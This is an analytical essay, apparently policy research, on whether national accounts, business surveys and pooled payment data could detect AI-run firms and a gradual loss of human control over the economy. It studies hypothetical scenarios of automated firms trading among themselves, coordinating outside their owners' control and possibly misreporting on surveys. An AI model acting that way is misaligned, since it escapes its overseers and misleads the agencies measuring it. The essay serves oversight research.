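Suppose company twelve pays company thirty-one $1,000 for sales forecasts, and company thirty-one pays company twelve $1,000 for advertising copy. Each uses up what it buys while selling goods to its customers. A company's contribution to GDP is its value added, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other firms and uses up in production. Both companies' sales and purchases rise by $1,000, so their value added doesn't change. If each paid the other $1 million instead, GDP would still be the same. This rule prevents double counting, because the price customers pay for a company's goods already covers the cost of the forecasts or advertising copy it bought.

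Now suppose each company builds a $1,000 server and sells it to the other. Each server will last for years, so it counts as investment. Neither buyer subtracts the server's cost, so GDP rises by $2,000.

The same computing can therefore add directly to GDP or not, depending on what the buyer does with it. In one example from Carpinelli and colleagues, a ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption if a person buys it for private use, but as an input that adds nothing directly to GDP if a company buys it for its staff. In another, time on Amazon's cloud counts as investment if OpenAI uses it to train a new model and records the cost as research.

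Imports can also make a boom in AI investment look much larger in the investment figures than in GDP. A server bought from Mexico adds to American investment, but the accounts then subtract it as an import. In the first quarter of 2025, technology investment seemed to contribute more than one percentage point to American growth, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting imports.

Trade in services among AI-run firms does not show up in GDP, but their capital purchases do. A group of firms that only exchanged services internally would run out of money, because it would have to buy electricity from outside and would have no outside income. To keep going, it would have to sell something to outsiders or attract outside funding. If it also expanded, the expansion should appear in GDP as investment.

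### Firms with few workers

No national series tracks revenue per employee at AI-run firms, so the nearest substitute is output per hour across the economy. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualised rate of 3.6%, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts growth over the whole year at 2.1%, which equals the average since 1947.

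Such an average could hide a lot of AI-run business. If AI-run firms with almost no human workers grew from nothing to 2% of output over four years, and nothing else changed, they would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Productivity has grown 0.6 points a year faster since late 2019 than in the previous business cycle, and economists have many other explanations for a difference of that size.

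Revenue per employee is more useful for picking out individual companies, although outsourcing raises it as well. A count of firms without employees would include the fifty suppliers if none of them has staff, but it also includes almost everybody who works alone. The US Census Bureau counted nearly 30 million such firms in 2022, and most were self-employed people, such as drivers and hairdressers. An increase in large firms without employees would be more informative, though holding companies and investment funds can also have huge revenues and no staff.

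A surge in new companies would fit LoPucki's prediction that AI-run firms would copy themselves, but it could have other causes. Applications to start a business in the United States rose by about half between 2019 and 2021, before AI agents could run a business. People who lost jobs in the pandemic and started selling online are a likelier cause of that rise. The fifty suppliers would also be too few to notice, at 0.001% of about 5 million applications a year.

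### Trade among AI-run firms and unclaimed profits

Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Critch and Russell, who warned of a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to trade with one another because those deals close faster. Once these companies could supply all their own needs, they would have no commercial reason to protect people.

Growing trade among AI-run firms, with less of their output reaching people, would be the most informative of these signals. No official series measures it, since nobody has a list of AI-run firms. A simple count of payments could mislead, as most of the payments that software makes through the x402 protocol turned out to circulate within linked groups of accounts.

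Specialisation can also increase the share of trade that takes place between firms. If a shoemaker that used to design, make and deliver its shoes starts buying design and delivery from two other firms, trade between firms rises while customers get the same shoes. To rule this out, investigators would have to follow the goods and services to their final buyers. Because specialisation can produce the same signal, its ratio is only about 3, even if somebody could measure it well.

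Retained profits seem to offer a more direct clue, because money that no person receives might no longer serve anyone. However, they legally belong to the company's owners and usually raise the value of their shares, which many shareholders prefer to a dividend taxed immediately. The latest figures also cover profits in general, not just retained profits. Bureau of Labor Statistics data show that American nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 17.8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

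A company might have no human recipient for its profits if it belonged to a closed ownership loop or a foundation. But charities and universities also keep profits without private owners, and people direct them. The signal would be much stronger if a company's owners voted for a payout and the company withheld it without a legal or financial reason. That might justify a likelihood ratio of 10, but it would appear in a court case or a shareholder complaint long before it affected a national total.

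### Computing and electricity

AI-run firms need computing, so heavy use of it is a possible measure of their activity. Large technology companies, most of which sell or use computing at large scale, invested $245 billion of capital in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's total.

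Paying customers are a good explanation for most of this growth. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. At those prices, companies would build data centres even if no AI system were seeking more computing for itself.

An electricity meter can't show whether a chip is helping a student with homework or buying cables for an AI-run company, and neither use would be evidence of lost control. A continued rise in computing use would be more notable if sales to people and human-run organisations weren't rising too.

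Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI systems could compete with people for scarce resources such as energy and land, which would push up the cost of necessities. A rise in electricity prices near data centres might be an early sign of this, although a human-owned aluminium smelter can also raise local prices.

### Who gains from a falling labour share

Journalists and labour economists usually read the low labour share as a shift towards human owners. CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* says more of the economy's gains are flowing to corporations and investors, and the Hiring Lab takes the same view. This seems the right starting point, because shareholders do receive dividends and sell shares for cash.

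Tax and wealth records can help show whether AI is concentrating income as well as displacing workers. If workers lose wages but most of them own shares that rise in value, AI has displaced them without concentrating income very much. If a thousand families receive nearly all the gains instead, AI has also concentrated income.

Kulveit and colleagues mention an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital isn't enough to keep power during rapid technological growth. English landowners, for example, were rich and powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost influence to entrepreneurs. The comparison is limited because power moved from one group of people to another, which is different from nobody being able to direct the economy.

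Chin and colleagues describe humanity's control as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that shape the future. By that standard, most people might still lack control if a few owners could redirect every company. But AI would not control that economy, and a remedy aimed at the AI systems would not address the owners' power.

### Whether people would resist

Critics of gradual scenarios doubt that the economy could move so far from human interests without resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, as when job losses weaken workers and make it easier to replace more of them. He thinks they leave out feedback that slows the process, as when workers who lose their jobs organise and win limits on AI.

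The critique describes several ways this resistance could arise. People respond to what they believe is happening, so fear of AI can change politics before AI has changed much else, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. People also act together, as when English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812 and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better able to organise because many of them are highly skilled.

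Countries would probably also respond differently from one another. The European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore expects several paths, with reversals and conflicts, instead of the single global decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Strong reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI might even prevent it.

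The best reply is that AI weakens the means of resistance. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. But the factories that defeated them still needed workers, who could later organise, whereas a fully automated factory would not need any.

Governments may become less responsive for a similar reason. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by taxes on AI with one that is funded by oil and doesn't need its citizens' work. Its claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is exaggerated. Those countries are a better example of the milder scenario, in which people live fairly comfortably but have little say in government. Norway also has plenty of oil, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and remains one. Strong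 institutions may therefore survive the change if they are already in place.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a remedy in one area can create dependence in another. If a government uses taxes on AI companies to pay displaced workers an income, the workers can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The worker protections that Jedlička expects to soften the shock could have this effect.

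People also have to notice a problem before they can resist it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) presents a scenario in which governments keep responding to visible emergencies while people's economic role slowly disappears. It has no data showing that this will happen, but the mechanism is plausible.

The critique is strongest against scenarios in which people become visibly poorer, since falling wages and lost jobs have often led to revolts. It is weaker if people lose influence but stay comfortable, because few would have an immediate reason to object. Jedlička also concedes that the gradual path could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts it.

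This dispute affects how researchers should use economic data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting might detect disempowerment early. These methods work best when a trend is fairly smooth, but if Jedlička is right, a law or a wave of strikes could reverse the trend within a year. Researchers could also compare countries that restrict AI-run firms with similar countries that don't.

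### Which combinations are informative

None of the published series can by itself show a loss of human control. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend using several imperfect signals instead of one metric, and deciding in advance which observations should make planners reconsider. Their report is about predicting advanced AI, but the advice applies here too.

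However, some signals add little to each other. The labour share is hourly pay divided by the value of what a worker produces in an hour. If output per hour rises faster than pay and prices don't change, the labour share falls and profit per unit usually rises. High productivity growth, high profits and a low labour share are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than three. High investment in technology adds little more, because companies with large profits have more to invest.

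Combining investment figures with evidence of whether people benefit would be more informative. Suppose that in the small economy, investment after depreciation stays high for ten years while consumption stays at 70, owners receive no more than before from dividends or selling shares, and AI-run firms sell a shrinking fraction of their output to people. An ordinary boom could explain the high investment, but it should eventually let somebody consume or spend more. The whole combination might deserve a likelihood ratio of 10 or more, although human owners could still have invested very badly or wanted to leave all their wealth to their grandchildren.

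Evidence about how firms respond to people would be better still. If owners told their companies to halve computing purchases and purchases across the industry didn't fall, neither a boom nor concentrated ownership would explain that very well. A tax on computing would be a weaker test, because a company under full human control might pay the tax and keep buying.

Inspectors could also estimate what share of AI-run firms are beyond their owners' control by testing whether the owners of randomly chosen firms can change or stop what their agents do. If 300 owners all succeeded, inspectors could be about 95% confident that the share was below 1%. This test would probably miss a rare group like the fifty suppliers. It would also miss owners who could intervene but never do, unless inspectors asked when each owner last overruled the agent.

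## What statistical agencies can and cannot see

Inspectors would need a list of AI-run firms to test a random sample of them. Statisticians call such a list a sampling frame. American agencies build the frames for most of their business surveys from payroll records, which a firm run by software may not have.

### One company's path through the records

Suppose company twelve is a Delaware LLC formed in March 2026. It has no employees and sells about $1 million of goods a year.

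Within days, the state has a record of the company's name and of the local firm that receives its legal papers. The owner then applies to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a tax number, which banks usually want before they open an account. On the form, the owner names a responsible person and gives the type of business and the number of employees expected. The Census Bureau publishes monthly counts of these applications, in which company twelve can't be distinguished from a new hairdresser who works alone.

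The first figures on the LLC's sales and costs arrive in April 2027, with the owner's tax return for 2026. An LLC with one human owner normally files no income tax return of its own, so the owner reports these figures on a form called Schedule C, which has no line for AI services.

Schedule C asks whether the owner "materially" participated in the business, which is close to a question about control. The IRS uses the answer to limit deductions for losses. But an owner can qualify by doing substantially all the work that any individual did for the business that year. If nobody else works there, the owner of an AI-run company might qualify with an hour's work, because the test counts only work done by people.

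The IRS passes tax records to the Census Bureau, which uses them for an annual count of businesses without employees. The owner (or the agent, if it prepares the return) picks the business's industry code from a list when filling out the tax form. The bureau publishes the number of firms and their total sales by industry and area, usually more than two years after the year they cover. The figures for company twelve's first year would therefore come out around 2029. They would count it as one of roughly 30 million firms and include no information on its profits or technology.

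The Census Bureau can't select company twelve for the surveys that ask about AI, however much the company sells. Goldschlag explains in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that the two main surveys, the Annual Business Survey and the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), sample only employers.

Hiring a part-time packer would slowly change that. The packer's wages would go into the state's unemployment insurance records, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses as the sampling frame for its monthly payroll survey. *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*, by Manning and Mance, reports that new employers reach this frame 7 to 9 months late. In practice, at least a year passes before BLS can sample them and collect their data. If the packer started in June 2026, the survey could include company twelve from mid-2027, as a business with one worker.

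The BTOS is faster but gets few replies. Goldschlag describes a sample of about 1.2 million employers, split into panels of about 200,000, with response rates of 10 to 15%. If all fifty suppliers hired a packer and the bureau sampled evenly from some six million employers, about ten of the fifty would be in the sample. Only one or two would reply to a given questionnaire, which would hardly be enough for an analyst to discover the group. The bureau also withholds any figure that might identify a respondent, which is why about 28% of the survey's state-level figures are missing.

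The suppliers' sales do enter GDP but are far too small to notice there. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first estimated third-quarter 2026 growth at an annual rate of 3.4%. A month later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised this to 4.3%. In an economy of about $32 trillion, that revision is worth roughly $70 billion at an annual rate. If each supplier adds $400,000 of value a year, as in the earlier example, the whole group adds $20 million.

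### Who fills in the questionnaire

If a questionnaire reaches company twelve, the agent will probably read it first, because it handles the company's correspondence. The agent could forward the questionnaire to the owner, ignore it or complete it.

Survey researchers already worry about a human version of this problem. According to Goldschlag, some argue that executives know more about a firm's technology than the junior employees who may receive a government form, and others disagree. At company twelve, the owner might know very little, while the agent has every order on file. The agent's answers about sales could easily be more accurate than the owner's, but its answer about whether a person controls the business would be much harder to trust.

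Agents could also make a survey look more precise than it is. Statisticians normally assume that respondents make their mistakes independently, so that errors tend to cancel out. Fifty copies of one model might all misread a question in the same way. If the answers of any two have a correlation of ρ, then *n* answers contain about as much information as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

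Fifty answers with a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as two independent answers (50/25.5). A statistician who treated all fifty as independent would publish a margin of error about five times too small.

As an inexpensive precaution, statistical agencies could ask on the survey form whether a person or software completed it. Most AI agents would have no reason to hide this, and the answers would give agencies an early estimate of how often software completes their surveys.

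### A question about use

From September 2023 to October 2025, the BTOS asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*. In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function. The share of firms answering yes rose from 10% to 17%, though their actual use of AI had presumably changed very little.

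The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of firms were using AI by the period ending 3 May 2026. The share was about 14% in retail and 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. The survey's new wording captures back-office work that the old wording missed, but it made the earlier results hard to compare with later ones. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* supports the change but also quotes a Census economist who objected that it meant starting all over again.

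Other surveys produce very different estimates. Goldschlag collected estimates of the share of American businesses using AI in 2025, and they ranged from 9% to 78%. The highest came from a survey of executives that counted robots and self-driving vehicles as AI, along with language models.

All these surveys measure whether a firm uses AI, which doesn't show whether AI runs the firm. A bakery whose manager drafts a job advertisement with a chatbot answers yes, and so does company twelve. The broader wording introduced in November 2025 probably made this problem worse by adding many firms that use AI only for minor tasks.

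A supplement to the BTOS came closer by covering AI use in 15 business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results and reports that about 18% of firms used AI in at least one function, and 57% of those used it in three or fewer. It would be sensible to look for AI-run businesses among firms that reported using AI in all 15, but the supplement doesn't show whether anybody checks the AI's work.

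Some of the survey's methods also make such firms harder to find. When the analysts weighted firms by employment, the share using AI rose from 18% to 32%, because large employers use it more. A firm with one packer has almost no effect on that weighted figure. The supplement also asked whether AI had replaced workers' tasks. Company twelve's owner could truthfully answer no, since the company never had any workers to replace.

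In Britain, surveys draw on a register that uses both VAT and payroll records, so a supplier without staff would normally be on it once its sales passed about £90,000 a year. But the Office for National Statistics' headline figures on AI use cover only businesses with 10 or more employees. Among those businesses, reported use rose from around 12% in late 2023 to around 35%.

### Industry codes, borders and prices

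Even a complete register would list the suppliers under different industries. The American industry classification dropped its separate category for online shops in a 2022 revision and now sorts retailers by what they sell. A supplier of phone cases would be classed as an electronics retailer, while one that sold kitchen hardware would fall under another code. An AI-run shop gets the same code as a family-run shop with the same stock.

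The companies that make and host AI models are scattered across the statistics too. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) explain in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that none of BEA's thousands of product categories covers only AI. The categories vary widely in detail, with three for types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking and only one for all engineering services.

National borders cause further gaps. Company twelve might be a Delaware company that rents a model from a California developer, which runs it on servers in Ireland. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, point out that production is hard to assign to one economy when the AI infrastructure is spread over several countries. American surveys of trade in services mostly collect reports from firms whose transactions run to millions of dollars a year, so they would miss a retailer's $20,000 AI bill.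 If the fifty suppliers registered in the Marshall Islands and shipped to American customers, their goods would be counted as imports, but no American business survey would cover the companies themselves.

Spending data alone don't show changes in what the money buys. If a shop paid $20,000 for AI services in both 2025 and 2026, its spending would look flat even if the model only wrote product descriptions in the first year and a better one ran the whole shop in the second. To record this as growth, statisticians would have to estimate how much the service improved. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) notes that quality-adjusted price falls of 20–30% a year are exceptional in official statistics, even for semiconductors. It estimates that the price of a given quality of AI output falls by about 94% a year. At that rate, $20,000 buys about 16 times as much as it did the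 year before, compared with a third more after a 25% fall.

Even a perfect price index would record that the shop received a much better service, but not that its owner had stopped making decisions, which is the change that matters most here.

### Estimating the size of the AI economy

Economist Anton Korinek, of the University of Virginia and the Anthropic Institute, and Patrick McKelvey, of the Bank of Canada, treat AI as if all the data centres and AI laboratories were on an island. The island imports electricity and human labour and exports the output of its models. They define AI GDP as the value of the island's final products minus these imports.

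Korinek and McKelvey start with estimates of the electricity that American AI data centres use. They use the power needs of each type of chip to work out how many hours the chips ran, and then multiply by hourly rental prices. This gives $219 billion of computing in 2025. They assume that developers used half of it to train and research models and half for inference (running finished models for customers). Because customers pay more than the cost of the computing, Korinek and McKelvey multiply the inference half by 1.5.

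| Part of AI GDP, 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 109.6 |
| Revenue from AI services | 164.4 |
| Minus electricity | 11.9 |
| Minus labour in AI services | 11.0 |
| Minus labour in data centres | 0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

This is a little under 1% of American GDP, similar to the revenue of the country's scheduled passenger airlines. The even split between training and inference is a guess based on anecdotal evidence, but changing it affects the total only modestly. If inference used 70% of the computing, the same method would give about $268 billion, and if it used 30%, about $233 billion. The markup matters more. Doubling the price of inference computing, instead of multiplying it by 1.5, would raise the total to about $306 billion.

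The growth rates are much less certain. In 2025, AI GDP grew by about 145% in current dollars and about 2,660% after adjusting for quality. Most of that gap comes from models doing better on benchmark tests at a lower price, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that test scores may be a poor guide to economic value. If all the improvement had passed directly into finished goods and services, it would have added about 4 percentage points to real GDP growth in 2025. They present this as an upper bound and don't claim that today's GDP figures are badly wrong.

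Federal Reserve economists see little sign of such a hidden boom. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on overall productivity appears small so far, and that the recent rise in productivity probably has older causes. Both papers could be right if the capacity to produce AI output has grown much faster than anyone's ability to use it.

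Coyle and Poquiz disagree more with the approach than with the numbers, because they doubt that measuring the AI industry's inputs and outputs would reveal a transformation of the economy. They compare AI to steam power. Input and output tables from the industrial revolution would have shown rising purchases of steam engines and rising sales of cotton, but not the factory system. Detecting that required counts of factories and of workers in towns. Coyle and Poquiz therefore want statistics on tasks, on how people spend their time and on how firms organise production. This seems the better approach for studying human control, which also depends on how a firm is organised.

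#### What BEA and the new international rules would count

BEA's staff favour a satellite account, an extra set of national accounts that isolates one activity without changing the main GDP figures. Highfill and colleagues describe three steps: statisticians pick the relevant product categories, estimate what share of each is AI, then use BEA's existing tables to calculate the value added and employment involved. The second step is the hard one, and would probably need private data or company reports, since new government surveys would take many years to produce usable figures.

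BEA's director promised in June that the bureau would publish experimental statistics on the size of the AI economy in 2026 (Arora 2026). In late November, BEA still listed them as planned for 2026. They will probably differ from Korinek and McKelvey's $250 billion estimate because BEA defines the AI economy differently. Arora's description includes data centre construction and energy use. Korinek and McKelvey subtract electricity as an import, and chips and buildings cancel out in their calculation because the island imports those too.

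The 2025 System of National Accounts, the manual countries follow when they calculate GDP, makes AI a distinct type of software and treats data as an asset, but countries will take years to adopt it. ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* explains that UK GDP still follows the 2008 edition, which doesn't mention AI, and sets out plans for a separate AI account in the meantime.

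Under both editions, software is something a firm owns or rents. If company twelve bought its agent outright, the agent would be an asset, like a forklift, and if it rents the agent, the fee is a running cost. Neither entry can show whether the software makes the firm's decisions. Korinek and McKelvey expect the line between capital and "an agent producing output" to blur, but their AI GDP would be the same whether people directed all of the chips or none of them.

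### Falling response rates and political pressure

Agencies are taking on this work while their existing surveys get worse. The response rate for the BLS payroll survey fell from about 60% before the pandemic to about 43% in 2025. In Britain, the response rate for the ONS's main labour market survey fell to about 17% in 2023, and the ONS temporarily stopped publishing estimates from it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Building a Future-Ready Evidence Base in the UK* attributes Britain's difficulties partly to falling response rates across rich countries and partly to avoidable weaknesses at the ONS, which had received more money after a critical review in 2016.

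Statistical agencies routinely revise their estimates. Manning and Mance consider this a strength, because late replies make the estimates more accurate, but politicians can treat revisions as evidence of bad faith. On 1 August 2025, the BLS cut its estimates of job growth in May and June by 258,000 in total. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and accused the bureau, without evidence, of rigging the numbers. The following month, a preliminary check against tax records suggested that the bureau's estimate of jobs in March 2025 was 911,000, or 0.6%, too high.

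Statistical agencies are also short of money. The administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut the BLS's budget by about 8%. A government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 stopped the household survey for a month, which left the United States without an official unemployment rate for October.

A statistic on human control would be especially vulnerable to this kind of pressure, because its definition would be contestable and an increase in firms that nobody controls would embarrass any government that had encouraged them. The vocabulary is also changing. An executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, and BEA is changing its publications to match. If the new term reaches questionnaires, a bakery that uses a chatbot might stop answering yes, and the BTOS would have a second break in its figures within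 about a year.

### Why agencies can't report a suspicious firm

Suppose a Census Bureau analyst combines tax, payroll and survey records and notices that fifty suppliers behave like one company. The analyst could not legally tell the Justice Department. Title 13 of the US Code allows the bureau to use firms' answers only for statistics, and an employee who reveals them can go to prison for up to five years. The analyst couldn't report the firms to the IRS either, although the IRS supplied the tax records. A separate law puts similar limits on BLS and BEA.

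Congress has strengthened these rules when enforcers found another way to get the data. In 1961, the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Trade Commission to demand the St. Regis Paper Company's own file copies of its census reports as part of an investigation of the company. Congress protected such copies the following year.

Confidentiality rules exist because statistical agencies depend on honest answers that they can't easily check. A company that expects its reply to reach prosecutors has a reason to answer falsely or not at all. AI-run firms might respond to that incentive more consistently than firms run by people, since an agent could weigh the legal risk of every answer. Questions about who controls a firm would be affected most, because an agency can compare reported sales with a tax return but has no similar record of who makes the decisions.

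British law is somewhat looser and lets the ONS disclose information for a criminal investigation. That exception would do little here, because firms whose agents have merely learned to stay out of each other's markets may not have committed a crime. A special exception for AI-run firms would probably reduce the data the agency collects, even if the danger seemed grave enough to justify disclosure. A voluntary survey that only 10–15% of firms answer would lose respondents if it frightened them, and the groups of most interest would be the first to stop replying.

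Agencies can still publish results that don't identify anyone. They might report that the behavior of small electronics retailers without employees is far more correlated than their use of the same AI model would explain, or that a growing share of these retailers have owners who never intervene. Enforcers could then use their own powers to investigate that industry.

### Measuring who decides

Most of the proposed remedies would measure how much AI the economy produces or uses. A satellite account would show the AI industry's size and workforce, which would help governments that want to tax AI. But it would classify company twelve as a retailer and count only the AI services it buys. Such accounts also need steady funding. The latest edition listed on BEA's *Digital Economy* page dates from December 2023 and covers the years up to 2022.

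Purchase data would help find firms that rely heavily on AI. Goldschlag reports that the 2025 round of another Census survey, the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, is due to ask what firms spend on AI. Its results arrive late, and by mid-2026 only the 2023 results were available. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a faster index, broken down by industry and region, of how much text and other data AI providers' models process. Providers would first remove customers' identities to protect privacy, but this would also prevent anyone from matching the usage to a particular firm's payroll.

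Goldschlag suggests giving agencies AI providers' customer records under the existing confidentiality rules, so that the agencies can link those records to tax and payroll data. An agency could then count firms with high sales, heavy AI use and no staff. This is probably the best available way to estimate how many AI-run firms exist, although it would miss those that run open models on their own computers. The agency also couldn't tell from the linked data whether the owners are in charge.

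To measure control, somebody has to ask about it. There is a good precedent in the Census Bureau's survey of management practices in manufacturing, which has asked how much a plant may spend on equipment without approval from headquarters. Jarmin (2026), in *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, draws the lesson from that survey that businesses can answer qualitative questions. The same approach could work for software:

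- What was the largest purchase last month that no person approved beforehand?
- When did a person last overrule or stop the software that runs this business?
- Could the business fill its orders for a week with that software switched off?

The first question measures how much authority the firm has delegated, but a firm can delegate authority without losing control. The second distinguishes owners who intervene from those who never do, and the third is about whether stopping the agent is a realistic option. If agencies repeated the questions every year, they could see gradual disempowerment as it happened, through increases in the largest unapproved purchase and in the time since the last intervention.

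These questions would have to go to firms without employees. The Census Bureau could start with those that sell more than, say, $500,000 a year, which would exclude most people who work alone but include company twelve. Coyle and Poquiz list AI-specific business registers among the possible new sources of data, and such a register could eventually provide a better list of firms to survey.

An agency could partly check owners' answers against linked records. If an owner reports halting all orders in the second week of May, payments to suppliers should fall soon afterwards, allowing for bills already due. The agency could compare reports with payments across thousands of firms and publish only the share in which the owner's instruction had the expected effect. This statistic would cover only owners who had tried to intervene, so the agency would still need to run a practical test on a random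 group of the others.

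## Combining weak evidence across institutions

A practical test of whether an owner controls a firm might take an inspector two days, so somebody first has to cut a million firms down to a list short enough to visit. No single method is accurate enough to do this.

### Two tests and a shared accountant

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 500 of a country's 1,000,000 firms belong to coordinated groups. A test on payment data correctly flags 80% of those firms and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It therefore flags 400 coordinated firms and 9,995 honest firms, so its precision is 400/10,395, or about 4%.

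A second test uses prices and has the same error rates. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first test, it flags 80% of the 400 true cases and 1% of the 9,995 false ones. That leaves 320 true cases and about 100 false ones, a precision of about 76%. Recall falls from 80% to 64%, because a firm now has to trigger both tests. An investigator who pursued every firm flagged by either test would catch 480 of the 500 true cases, but would also have to clear nearly 20,000 honest firms.

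Most of the improvement depends on the two tests making unrelated mistakes. Suppose 10,000 of the honest firms share an accountant, who pays all their bills in one batch and tells them all to raise prices in the same week. Each test wrongly flags half of these clients but fewer of the other honest firms, so its overall false positive rate is still 1% and, judged separately, it looks as good as before. But both tests flag 2,500 of the accountant's clients and about 25 other honest firms, so the combined precision is only 320/2,845, or 11%.

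Each test has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.01, or 80, when used alone. But among firms the first test has flagged, the second flags 80% of the guilty and 25% of the innocent, so its ratio is about 3. An investigator who multiplied 80 by 80 would be far too confident that a firm flagged by both tests was guilty.

Investigators who know about the accountant can fix much of this by comparing each firm with the accountant's other clients. If they don't know, they could investigate a random sample of the flagged firms and see what the innocent ones have in common. It also helps to pick tests that innocent firms would fail for different reasons. A shared accountant can explain why firms pay their bills on the same day, but not why company ten repeatedly loses money to protect company nine.

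The result also depends on how many guilty firms there are. If the country had just one group of fifty, two independent tests would flag 32 of its members and about 100 honest firms. If it had no such group, the tests would still flag about 100 firms, and the flags would look the same.

### What pooling added in simulations

Different institutions usually hold the data for different tests. The two best-known experiments on pooling such data come from the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub. Both used synthetic data and focused on money laundering.

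The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, with accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. The simulation included laundering networks that split money across layers of accounts or kept payments below reporting thresholds. The project then compared what software could find using data from one institution, one country or all six countries.

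Fixed rules applied to one institution's data found at most 25% of the launderers. A graph neural network with data from all six countries found about 80%. The best model still found about 75% when account details were encrypted and random noise was added to the payments to protect privacy, with up to 80% fewer false alarms than the fixed rules.

Part of this gain came from better software rather than pooling. For every 100 false alarms fixed rules raised at a single institution, machine learning on the same institution's data raised about 60, and machine learning on national data raised about 25. Pooling therefore accounted for roughly 35 of the 75 false alarms eliminated.

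Aurora also tested federated learning, in which institutions train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of payment data. This protects privacy better, and it helped each institution find more launderers among its own customers. It was worse at finding links between launderers at different institutions, which are the main evidence against a group like the fifty suppliers.

*Project Hertha*, a later experiment by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, better isolates the benefit of pooling because the banks and the payment system used the same kind of model. It simulated 308 million payments among 1.8 million British accounts at eight banks. The banks knew their own customers well. The payment system covered all eight banks but had only the time, amount, purpose and coded account identifiers for each payment.

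When each model flagged 1% of accounts, the banks alone found 44% of the illicit accounts and the payment system alone found 39%. Adding the payment system's risk scores to the banks' models raised the banks' share to 49%, a relative improvement of about 12%. This is far less than Aurora's headline figure of up to three times as many launderers. The improvement was 26% for laundering patterns missing from the training data, and accuracy doubled for some schemes that spread across many accounts and banks.

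The banks had to use past cases to learn when to rely on the payment system's scores, because trusting those scores alone gave worse results than the banks' own models. This requires confirmed cases, which nobody has for coordinated AI-run firms. Without labelled cases, the payment system's model found only 6% of illicit accounts, and 92–95% of its alerts were false.

Hertha didn't simulate business accounts, so its results have little bearing on trade between suppliers. Aurora included businesses, but its laundering schemes lasted at most 14 days, whereas the suppliers' pattern took 18 months to develop. Aurora's report also notes that payment data can miss laundering through trade, because investigators often need invoices, shipping records and product prices to detect it. In July 2025, the BIS Innovation Hub described a second phase of Aurora that would include trials in real settings.

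### What happened when banks shared real data

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched an information-sharing scheme called COSMIC with six large banks in April 2024. One of the three risks it covers is the misuse of companies, which makes it more relevant to AI-run firms than most anti-money-laundering projects. Fintech News Singapore reports that the shared information helped identify suspicious networks and led banks to report more suspicious transactions and close a "significant number" of accounts. MAS plans to add more banks and more types of crime within two years.

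These results are encouraging but can't be compared with Aurora's or Hertha's, because the report gives no recall, precision or count of mistakes. COSMIC also doesn't pool everyone's payments. Banks share information on customers who show signs of possible financial crime, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026). If six banks each found nothing odd about their own portion of the fifty suppliers, they would have no reason to start sharing information.

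Five Dutch banks tried a broader approach by setting up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to look for suspicious patterns across their combined transactions. According to ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring*, each bank would review TMNL's alerts alone and not report the outcome back, partly to comply with privacy law and partly to avoid alerting suspects. TMNL would therefore have lacked the feedback that Hertha describes as essential for keeping a model accurate.

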